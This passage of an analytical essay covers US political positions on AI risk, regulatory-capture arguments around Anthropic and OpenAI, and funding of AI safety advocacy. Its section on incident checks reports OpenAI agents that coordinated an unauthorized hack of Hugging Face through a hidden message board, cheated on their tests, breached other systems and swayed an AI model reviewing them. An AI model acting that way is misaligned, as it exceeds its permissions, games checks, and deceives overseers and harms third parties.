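Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, made the opposite mistake and took an explicit warning about human survival to be about jobs. He read out Altman's sentence about the threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which he called his own "biggest nightmare". Altman answered the question about jobs. Marcus then pointed out that Altman had not told the senators his worst fear, and Altman replied that the industry might "cause significant harm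 to the world".

Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a license. He asked each witness whether AI developers should need one, and whether a new agency should issue it. Altman and Marcus agreed. Montgomery preferred to use existing regulators, and Graham told her he could not understand how anyone could do without an agency for "the most transformative technology maybe ever". He also wanted the agency to be able to take away a company's license and put it out of business. Three years later, a Republican president's executive order expressly ruled out any mandatory license.

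Blumenthal had changed his emphasis by 25 July, when the subcommittee heard Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, he speaks of human extinction and of an AI that resists being turned off, and asks for licenses and independent audits. He attributes the fears to experts, including the three witnesses, "who know firsthand the potential for harm". The public statement on extinction had come out between the two hearings. In this case, the concern seems to have passed from scientists to a Democrat who had not shared it ten weeks earlier.

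Hawley listed his four priorities the same day as workers, children, consumers and national security. His "true nightmare" was a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI and became governments unto themselves. He and Senator Richard Blumenthal had just introduced a bill to let Americans sue AI companies. The two senators had quite different fears but agreed on this remedy. "Make no mistake, there will be regulation," Blumenthal said in September, according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*.

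Pelosi's view at the time is known only secondhand. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told NOTUS that she had called AI the most important issue Congress was going to face. But in August 2024 she publicly opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, calling it well-intentioned but ill-informed.

### What Trump said in 2024

Trump brought up AI himself during his 2024 campaign, in an answer about digital currency. He told Maria Bartiromo of Fox Business that AI was "maybe the most dangerous thing out there of anything", in an interview that The Washington Times (2024) covered on 2 February. He called it a "tremendous problem in terms of security" and said that there was "no real solution" and that something had to be done fast. His example was a fake video in which he appeared to endorse a product.

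Trump developed the point in June on a podcast hosted by the influencer Logan Paul. He described a fake video in which the American president announces that nuclear missiles will hit a rival country in about 13 minutes. Such a video would pose a catastrophic risk, because the rival's leader might fire first and start a nuclear war. TIME's *Trump Worries AI Deepfakes Could Trigger Nuclear War* reports that Trump said he had asked Musk whether such a leader could tell that the video was fake, and that Musk had said there was no way.

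In the same conversation Trump called AI a "superpower" that writes "beautifully", so selective quotation could make him look like either an enthusiast or an alarmist. Spectrum News 13 (2024) led its story with his prediction that AI would put speechwriters out of work and described his concern as mostly about deepfakes. The Washington Examiner's *Social media influencer Logan Paul interviews former President Donald Trump* quotes him calling the fake endorsement "very disconcerting" and "alarming". He also wanted the United States to take the lead over China in AI, and still does.

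Trump's 2024 remarks conflict with his 2026 "hoax" posts more on some risks than on others. He told Paul that some people say AI "takes over the human race", but did not say whether he agreed, so his later rejection of that idea was more a change of tone than a contradiction. But his post, as quoted by the Los Angeles Times, also included "all other things bad" in the hoax, and in 2024 he had described one very bad possibility in detail. He had also said that "they better get working on this right now", which is hard to reconcile with the view that AI needs no guardrail except a strong president. He did take a small step on deepfakes in 2025, when he signed the Take It Down Act, which bans the publication of intimate images without consent, including ones made with AI. The law does not cover deepfakes such as a fake announcement of a missile launch.

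### Four senators on AI and weapons

On 16 April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney (Republican, Utah), Jerry Moran (Republican, Kansas), Jack Reed (Democrat, Rhode Island) and Angus King (independent, Maine) proposed federal oversight of frontier models. *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024), published by King's office, presents the proposal as the first framework in Congress to deal only with extreme risks. The letter published by Reed's office (2024) names four such risks: the development of biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons. Developers of the most advanced models would have to guard against all four. The senators said they did not intend the framework to replace proposals about other risks.

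All four risks involve people misusing AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its warnings about loss of control, praised the framework in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) but objected to that limit. It wanted the senators to also cover AI systems that cause a catastrophe even though their users mean well. Romney spoke of actions that could lead to "existential" consequences in an interview for Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024), but judging by the framework, he probably meant weapons.

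In mid-2024, only a minority of lawmakers in either party took an interest in extreme risk from AI. Roll Call wrote that only "a handful" planned to press the issue, after a bipartisan Senate report on AI had largely sidestepped it. The four senators continued their work, and in December they and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced a bill to guard against such threats. Senator Angus King's office announced it in *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan "Preserving American Dominance in AI Act"* (2024). Romney retired from the Senate two weeks later.

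### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, a one-sentence demand for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Russell, who signed, argued that the demand was not a ban in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures. That seems to understate it, since nobody knows whether the conditions can be met. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety described the statement in its newsletter.

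The political range of the first signatories was unusually wide. The organizer's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), names Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama, also signed, as did the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* reports that former congressmen from both parties signed too.

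The organizers wanted that range. O'Brien describes the inclusion of Bannon and Beck as an attempt to appeal to Trump's movement, so the list can't show how common the view is on the right. It does show that some of Trump's allies would put their names to it against the White House's wishes. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* points out that Moore was one of Trump's earliest supporters and advisers. Only the week before, David Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering". (The Future of Life Institute gives money to Transformer's publisher, as the article discloses.)

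A signature also doesn't show which danger a person had in mind. The preamble lists economic obsolescence, lost freedoms, national security and possible human extinction, and a signatory might care about only one of these. Moore gave his reason in the press release, objecting to "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control".

### Different politicians mean different risks

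The next table groups these statements, and a few others from the politicians' colleagues, by kind of danger. Some people appear more than once.

| Kind of risk | Democrats and allied independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Clinton (2017), Blumenthal (July 2023), Rice, Sanders (2026) | Bannon, Moore |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Obama (2016), Blumenthal (July 2023), Reed, King | Romney, Moran |
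| Deepfakes and manipulation | Amy Klobuchar (2023) | Hawley (May 2023), Trump (2024) |
| Jobs | Clinton (2017), Blumenthal (2023) | Hawley (July 2023) |
| Children | Greg Landsman (2026) | Hawley (July 2023), DeSantis, Cox |
| Censorship | None | Vance, DeSantis |
| Unclear | Pelosi, Obama (2026), Clinton (2026) | Greene, Cruz (2026) |

Loss of control fits the Democratic version of the claim best. Blumenthal and Sanders named it while in office, whereas Bannon and Moore have never held elected office. Hawley is a partial exception because he later included loss of control in a bill he wrote with Blumenthal. The sample is too small to say much about the parties as a whole, but Hawley's 2023 remarks and those of DeSantis and Cox are not proof that Republicans share the fear of extinction.

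The weapons category includes politicians from both parties from the start. Their concerns also matter more for frontier AI oversight than concerns about children or jobs, because a law against the misuse of powerful models has to deal with the companies that build them. Concern about children can lead to quite different measures. In March 2026, for example, Florida governor DeSantis directed state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on a training course for crisis counselors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions.

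Censorship appears only on the Republican side. In a speech in Paris in February 2025, Vance promised that American AI would not become a tool for authoritarian censorship. CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists censorship among the points on which the White House's March 2026 framework asked Congress to act, along with children, electricity costs, intellectual property and public education. A politician could support action on all of these without taking the risk of human extinction seriously.

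Concern about jobs and chatbots crosses party lines more easily. In *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Weigel (2025) found Trump's supporters and Democrats worrying about the same things, such as lost work and lonely men talking to machines. Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, complained to NOTUS about chatbots "saying dangerous things to our kids", a complaint that Republicans such as DeSantis or Cox might also have made.

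### Who changed position after January 2025

Trump's AI policy changed more than his rhetoric. Soon after he returned to office, he rescinded Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI oversight. In September 2025, a year before the "hoax" posts, he told the United Nations General Assembly that AI could be one of the great things ever but could also be dangerous.

Vance was already sceptical of warnings about AI as a senator. In July 2024 he told a hearing that executives of large technology companies talk about terrible dangers to get rules that suit them. In Paris he dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". He sounded less certain in a *New York Times* interview in May 2025. Asked whether the government could pause AI if it became dangerous, he said he did not know, because China might not pause.

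In May 2025 Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, voted for the House budget bill that contained the moratorium on state AI laws. In June she said she had not known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted no if she had, because nobody could tell what AI would be capable of in ten years. In November she wrote that states "must retain the right to regulate and make laws on AI and anything else", as Weigel quotes her. The words "and anything else" suggest that she was defending states' power to make laws at least as much as warning about AI.

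Cruz's move was more surprising because he had led the Senate campaign for the moratorium in 2025. In November 2026 he told reporters that he hoped the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to an Associated Press story carried by WFTV. His party had just lost the Senate, so he had a practical reason to sound cooperative. He also rejected a proposal for a separate Senate committee on AI, which would have taken the subject away from his own committee. Still, he could have talked about innovation, as he had before, so his choice to raise catastrophic risk suggests that he didn't consider the danger a Democratic invention.

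In November 2025 Sanders, a Vermont independent who votes with the Democrats, posted a video saying that AI was not inherently bad and that what mattered was who controlled it and for what purpose. By December 2026 he was calling for a permanent ban on superintelligence and told the Senate it was "insane" to keep building a technology that experts say "we cannot control", as CityNews reported. His earlier position is familiar from a critic of billionaires, but the ban would apply no matter who owned the company.

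Hawley and Blumenthal kept working together, and Hawley grew more hostile to the industry. At a conservative conference in September 2025, he said that Americanism and the "transhumanist revolution" could not coexist. In September 2026, nine years after she first proposed a national commission, Clinton suggested putting one "on warp speed", an approving reference to Trump's program for COVID-19 vaccines. That same week, Obama told Democratic donors that AI was moving fast in private hands and could be dangerous, but he did not name a particular danger. He plainly wanted his party to campaign on the issue, and in that respect Trump's complaint about Democrats has a basis.

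At the July 2023 hearing, Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, warned that if senators did not act soon, their work could "decay into not just partisanship but inaction". NOTUS found that by June 2026, views of AI in Congress largely followed party lines. Magaziner said the "hands-off approach" Trump took at the start of his term had "really set things back in Congress".

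## Whether AI companies staged the alarm

Blumenthal's fear of extinction came from expert witnesses, including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. A politician can be sincere about the danger of AI and still be repeating a sales pitch. People who blame the AI companies claim that this happened, and that the companies exaggerated or invented the danger because fear is good for business.

The companies have something to gain, and parts of what Anthropic proposes would hurt its rivals. But most of the companies have lobbied against regulation, and the rules Anthropic supported spare small firms. Outside investigators also confirmed the Hugging Face attack, which Amodei gave as one of his two reasons for slowing down.

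### How regulation could enrich an AI company

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to license American airlines, approved no new trunk carriers (major long-distance airlines) in 40 years. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) uses the board as an example of regulatory capture and applies the same reasoning to AI. An audit is a fixed cost that a large company can easily absorb but a start-up cannot. Liability grows with the harm a product does, so it would cost the market leaders more. A company trying to protect its lead would therefore ask for audits and keep quiet about liability, which the article accuses Amodei of doing.

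Suppose testing, audits and incident reports cost any developer $12 million a year. The table shows this cost as a share of revenue for three invented companies. The leader and the challenger both train models with more than 10^26 operations.

| Who must comply | Leader, $20 billion in revenue | Challenger, $600 million | Start-up, $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every developer | 0.06% | 2% | 60% |
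| Developers with over $500 million in revenue | 0.06% | 2% | Nothing |
| Developers that train models above 10^26 operations | 0.06% | 2% | 60% if it trains such a model, otherwise nothing |

Without a threshold, the rule would crush the start-up and barely touch the leader. A revenue threshold reverses that, since the start-up pays nothing and gains a small advantage over the other two. A compute threshold helps a start-up that builds on somebody else's model, but one that trains its own frontier model still pays the full amount. (It must have raised a lot of money to train one, so $12 million would weigh less on it than its revenue suggests.)

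Neither threshold helps the challenger, which pays a share of its revenue about 33 times as large as the leader's. The capture argument is strongest here, because a market leader has more to fear from the company just behind it than from a start-up. Still, a cost of 2 percent of revenue would put few companies out of business.

If lawsuits cost every developer 1 percent of revenue, the leader would pay $200 million and the start-up $200,000. That is fairer to small firms, but a start-up whose model enables a billion-dollar cyberattack can't pay for the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it less reason to be careful. The thresholds also exempt such firms from audits, on the assumption that they don't have dangerous models.

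### Sacks and Anthropic

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks replied on X to a post by Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who ran its policy work. Sacks accused the company of regulatory capture and called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

Clark found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, would prefer a single federal standard, and had backed SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law for AI developers, only because Congress had made no progress. He argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone, and compared them to the labels on food and medicine. He also wanted to avoid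 the "reactive, restrictive regulatory approach" that he thought had hurt nuclear power. Clark did admit to a business motive, which was that light rules now might prevent heavy ones after an accident, but this differs from the motive Sacks alleged.

A week later, Amodei published a statement correcting what he called inaccurate claims about Anthropic's policies and stressing his agreement with Vice President JD Vance. The investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm had a stake in Anthropic, also defended the company. Nolan reported that Elon Musk endorsed Sacks in one word.

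Sacks has interests too. His venture capital firm had invested in an AI start-up that sells to federal contractors, according to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*. Gizmodo also found little evidence that one company had caused the states to pass AI laws, which is a bigger problem for his charge.

Sacks is the best-known advocate of the company version, but he did not go as far as saying that the danger was imaginary. On his podcast in May 2025, he called loss of control and widespread job losses "legitimate things to worry about", though he complained that people were hyping them beyond the evidence. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), which takes his side, quotes the remark in full.

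He renewed the charge in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker said on the same podcast that Amodei expected Anthropic to end up as perhaps the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Amodei wrote on X that the company tried hard to propose rules that slowed frontier developers and gave smaller competitors an advantage. Many of those rules exempted companies with low revenue or low spending on training, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*

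Sacks replied that any AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with long queues. He said models would wait in line for approval while China raced ahead. On the podcast, he dismissed an industry-run regulator modeled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers, as a "fig leaf" for a government agency. But his comparison with a queue points to a weakness in the capture argument. A long wait for approval hurts the company with the most valuable model to release the most, and would protect that company only if its rivals had to wait longer.

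Kahn conceded that big restaurant chains probably comply with food safety rules more easily than small restaurants do. But San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison works where compliance costs are modest, but it is of little use for judging a market where, as Amodei accepts, the price of computing power already concentrates the business in a few companies.

### Critics on the left and the charge of hype

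Another suspicion is that frightening claims advertise the product, because buyers may infer that a machine powerful enough to end the world can also write good software. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that predictions of doom and of abundance are two forms of the same hype, and that both greatly exaggerate the technology's power and distract from the harm it already does.

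Other left-wing critics take the danger more seriously but distrust the companies warning about it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. But he points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, with talk of a $30 trillion market. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf and Noah treat the companies' motives as a reason for tougher public rules, while Trump's allies cite them to argue against any.

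The advertising theory explains some warnings better than others. When Anthropic said that Mythos could find weaknesses in the world's software, banks and governments had a reason to want access. It is harder to see how a company sells more by admitting that its agents attacked a business nobody had told them to attack. Sacks made this point himself in September 2026, when he wrote that the market "already punishes models that behave in unpredictable or unauthorized ways".

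Baker's complaint doesn't fit the theory either. He said Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI, fed opposition to data centers and made business difficult for AI companies. Amodei instead blamed a "crisis of trust", saying the industry had not yet delivered on its promises. Anthropic's own sales hadn't suffered. Its revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026, more than seven times the pace at the end of 2025, although Kahn attributes much of the growth to demand for its coding tools.

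### Would the rules enrich the companies or bankrupt them?

Sacks thinks regulation would enrich the companies, while Trump thinks it would ruin them. But in a post quoted in The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, Trump wrote that the regulation would bankrupt them "if strongly implemented". Both men could therefore be right if the companies are calling for strict rules in public but counting on weak ones in practice.

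If Sacks is right, we should expect the companies to support regulation, especially where it burdens someone else. If Trump is right about the cost, they should fight any bill that would bind them, unless they think the danger is worse than the cost. If they are only pretending to want strict rules, the bills they write should be mild.

Most AI companies have acted as you would expect if Trump is right about the costs of government regulation. They have largely lobbied against it, and Anthropic is one of the few exceptions, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, even though it was aimed at the largest models and would have spared most small developers. Musk supported it. OpenAI said it could "live with" SB 53 only after the legislature had passed it, and Meta called that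 law a step in the right direction.

Anthropic's record is mixed. Gizmodo counts it among the opponents of SB 1047, which is only partly right. The company refused to support the original bill, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of an amended version probably outweighed the costs. It was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, and it opposed the moratorium on state AI laws. A company that wanted a federal agency under its control would be unlikely to want states to write stricter rules.

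In October 2026, Politico obtained a confidential bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). SB 1047 had defined a catastrophe using a threshold of $500 million. Anthropic's bill is the best evidence that a company was asking for regulation it expected to withstand easily. But the high threshold protects rivals' models from being blocked as much as Anthropic's, so the bill is poor evidence that Anthropic was trying to shut them out.

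Amodei went further on 30 November in an outline for legislation, which proposed compulsory risk assessments and tests, outside evaluators inside the companies, a waiting period before a new model could help build its successor, and a power to block training or deployment when safeguards fell behind. States could pass stricter laws. Companies would remain liable for harm even if they had followed the rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). That provision addresses Townhall's objection in September that Amodei was silent about liability.

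He also asked the government to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off Chinese access to foreign data centers, and act against distillation (training one model on another's answers). These measures would clearly hurt Anthropic's competitors, but those competitors are Chinese, and many Republicans want the same restrictions for national security reasons.

The rest of the industry did not quickly join Amodei. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that his proposals had met with a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Some on the left thought them too weak. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who had joined Bernie Sanders in proposing a ban on superintelligence, wrote that "blog posts are nice" but laws were better, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

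### The calls to slow down in September 2026

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of disobedient agents could do. He wanted companies to let in outside evaluators, then agree on common limits with the help of democratic governments, and finally include authoritarian states. Anthropic would take the first step alone.

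Sam Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would let in evaluators too. Musk, who had sided with Sacks a year earlier, wrote "Dario is right". He later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back releases is a much weaker commitment than slowing research, because an unreleased model can still escape during testing or help build its successor.

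Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sacks argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had a "duopoly" on the most capable models and could stop without anyone's permission if they were frightened by what they saw in the lab. The next day he told CBS News, "If you can't control it, then don't do it", according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*.

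This is a good test of sincerity, but a company that slows down alone falls behind those that don't, and could leave a less careful developer in the lead. The companies would want an agreement, and American antitrust law makes it legally risky for competitors to agree to limit what they produce. Sacks was inconsistent on this point. He told the two companies to stop pretending that they needed an exemption from antitrust law, then wrote that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was for them "to agree not to build it".

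An agreement could still serve the companies' interests. If everyone slows down equally, whoever is ahead stays ahead. Amodei acknowledged this when he wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company that believed in the danger would want the agreement, but so would one that only wanted to keep its lead. Steps that a company takes alone, and that hurt its own business, are better evidence that it believes in the danger.

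Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei denied that a security incident was the reason. Townhall put the gap between the best closed and the best open models at about four months, so six weeks is roughly a third of that lead. However, Anthropic planned to wait only 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, while Amodei wanted the law to require 60 to 90. Anthropic's shares also rose by about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One morning's trading proves little, but it doesn't suggest that investors thought Anthropic was damaging itself.

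### OpenAI's share offering and the employees' letter

Altman also said on 12 September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. He called it an "ill-advised moment" and said a 10 percent chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade was unacceptable. By late September he was saying the company would not rush to go public before it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026).

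Safety may have helped to settle the date of OpenAI's trillion-dollar offering, but the delay is weak evidence of sacrifice because the company had been leaning toward 2027 for months. According to Business Today's *2026 public debut*, the New York Times reported in June that OpenAI was considering such a delay, at a time when shares in Musk's SpaceX had fallen sharply. In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", though she left open an earlier date. Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an 'ill-advised moment' for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* reports that the company had raised $122 billion in March and did not need the money from an offering immediately. Anthropic, whose chief executive had called for the slowdown, went ahead with its own offering in the autumn.

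The employees' letter of July 2026 is better evidence that the alarm did not begin as a plan by the executives. Amodei linked to the letter in his September essay at the words "pacing the frontier", so the idea had supporters among the staff about two months before he and Altman took it up in public. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had also spoken openly about existential risk in the week before the essay.

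Employees aren't disinterested either, since many own shares and would profit from successful hype. Their managers might have welcomed the letter. But Amodei was working on AI risks in 2016, five years before he and his co-founders started Anthropic, so he can't have taken up the subject to sell its products.

### Who checked the incidents

The evidence for the July attack on Hugging Face comes from outside researchers as well as OpenAI. OpenAI let three of them investigate: Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, a contractor from the safety nonprofit Redwood Research. They confirmed in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI's agents had coordinated a hack of Hugging Face over several days, using a message board that nobody had authorized. About 1,200 agents had worked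 together to cheat on their tests.

The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI dictated the terms and restricted it to the week of the attack, although the agents had been breaking through other systems for two months. It allowed the researchers into its offices for only a few days, The Indian Express reported. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected any, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" because the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it.

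These limits leave doubt about the details and full extent of the incident, but they are odd for a company trying to spread alarm, which would have wanted investigators to see all two months. To stage the incident, the company would also have had to get Hugging Face's cooperation or actually break into another business, and a real break-in would still show that its models could do it.

Sacks objected that METR was not independent because it had close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. This matters for Amodei's plan, since he named METR as the kind of evaluator companies should let in, and METR could gain from rules that require evaluators. It matters less for the Hugging Face report, because OpenAI's technical report described the same attack, and OpenAI, as Anthropic's main competitor, had no reason to invent a humiliating failure for Anthropic's benefit. Sacks also treated "the Hugging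 Face episode" as real in the post where he questioned METR.

A reader can accept that the attack happened and still doubt the investigators' judgments about future models. Cotra wrote that the episode felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

Anthropic and Meta also reported smaller incidents with rogue agents. A company's report about itself is weaker evidence than an outside investigation, but these reports hurt the companies that made them and gave their critics in Congress an argument. In September, Josh Hawley and Blumenthal cited the agents' attacks when they pressed for a vote on their bill to create a federal testing program, and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

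Companies have a stronger reason to hide such failures than to invent them. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, told The Indian Express that he believed the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented but could not be sure, because companies could still choose whether to report such incidents.

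## Who pays for AI safety advocacy and for its opponents

Sacks's complaint about METR's ties was part of a broader argument about donors. In November 2025, he wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of rich effective altruists had used $1 billion of "propaganda money" to manufacture the American public's distrust of AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*).

A few donors paid for much of the organized AI safety movement, and some of the people behind its election spending remain anonymous. But Americans were worried about AI before that spending began, and most of them seem to be worried about something other than human extinction, the donors' main concern. AI investors have also paid for an election network on a similar scale.

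### The billion-dollar figure

Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a tech culture researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it. She traces much of their money to four donors: Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX. She considers the movement top-down, with no grassroots.

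Her map includes university labs and blogs as well as campaign groups. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the reality was "more fragmented and less sinister". Groups that share a donor and use the same terms don't necessarily coordinate, but a group that depends on one donor has good reason to avoid upsetting him.

Weiss-Blatt explained her billion-dollar figure in a post preserved in *Test Information Space*, a collection of bookmarks. She had two earlier totals from public data, $500 million and $883 million. Neither included $665 million that had gone to the Future of Life Institute, and adding it gave her about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. The post gives no years for either total, but they probably cover about a decade, because Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, has made grants since 2014.

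Nearly all of the $665 million came from a single cryptocurrency gift that Buterin made in 2021. That gift accounts for more than half of the lower total. An institute can take many years to spend such a gift, so its size is a poor measure of how much anyone had spent on persuading the public by 2025. Leaving the gift out would also be misleading, because the institute organized both the 2023 pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence.

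Weiss-Blatt calls Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest donor. Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders* puts the foundation's AI safety grants at $336 million, about 60 percent of the field's outside funding. The wiki is largely machine-compiled, so this is a rough figure at best. If it is right, the field had received about $560 million, close to Weiss-Blatt's lower total before she added the institute's money. Buterin's one gift would then be about twice Open Philanthropy's total, so she could not count it in full and still call Open Philanthropy the largest donor by far.

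Much of this money had nothing to do with advocacy. Roytburg describes the billion as paying for efforts to "study or mitigate" existential risk, and Open Philanthropy has funded technical research inside AI companies. In 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI, whose president now funds opponents of AI safety advocacy. Open Philanthropy spent about $50 million on AI safety in 2024, according to the wiki. By comparison, OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia spent $50.9 million on lobbying Congress in 2025, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI*, although some of that will have been for lobbying on other subjects.

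An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that AI had enormous potential but also posed "unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. The foundation described the work it supports as nonpartisan and did not dispute the sums. The foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, declined to comment for an April report by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The newspaper noted that Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, which bears on the regulatory capture argument.

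### Donor-funded staff in Congress

Donors' influence is easier to trace in Washington than in public opinion. A Politico investigation in October 2023 found that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of fellows working on AI in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Few congressional offices can afford their own AI expert. A free one can therefore have a lot of influence over the questions a senator asks or the wording of a bill, and voters can't easily find out who paid for that expert.

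Two months later, Politico found that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for another group of AI fellows in Congress, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Any objection to the first program applies to this one too. The influence of fellows from either program might explain why a particular remedy, such as a license or a computing threshold, got into a bill, but the fellows had no obvious way to change public opinion.

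### Two networks in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future started in August 2025 as a super PAC for the AI industry. Its main aim is a single federal framework that would preempt stronger state rules, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a profile based on campaign filings. Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm has invested in OpenAI, gave it $50 million between them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million. Leading the Future supports Democrats through a super PAC called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission.

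Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First later that year to oppose it. Public First also has an arm for each party. Its parent, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026.

Both groups claim more money than appears in their federal filings. Leading the Future (2026) reported receiving $50.3 million by the end of 2025 to the Federal Election Commission, but it told NOTUS (2026) that it and its affiliates and nonprofits had raised a combined $125 million. By April 2026 it claimed more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Public First Action said in June that it had raised over $80 million. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026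 election* attributes half of that to Anthropic, but in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), a person familiar with the matter says the company had given nothing beyond its first $20 million. Unless Anthropic gave again over the summer, its share was about a quarter.

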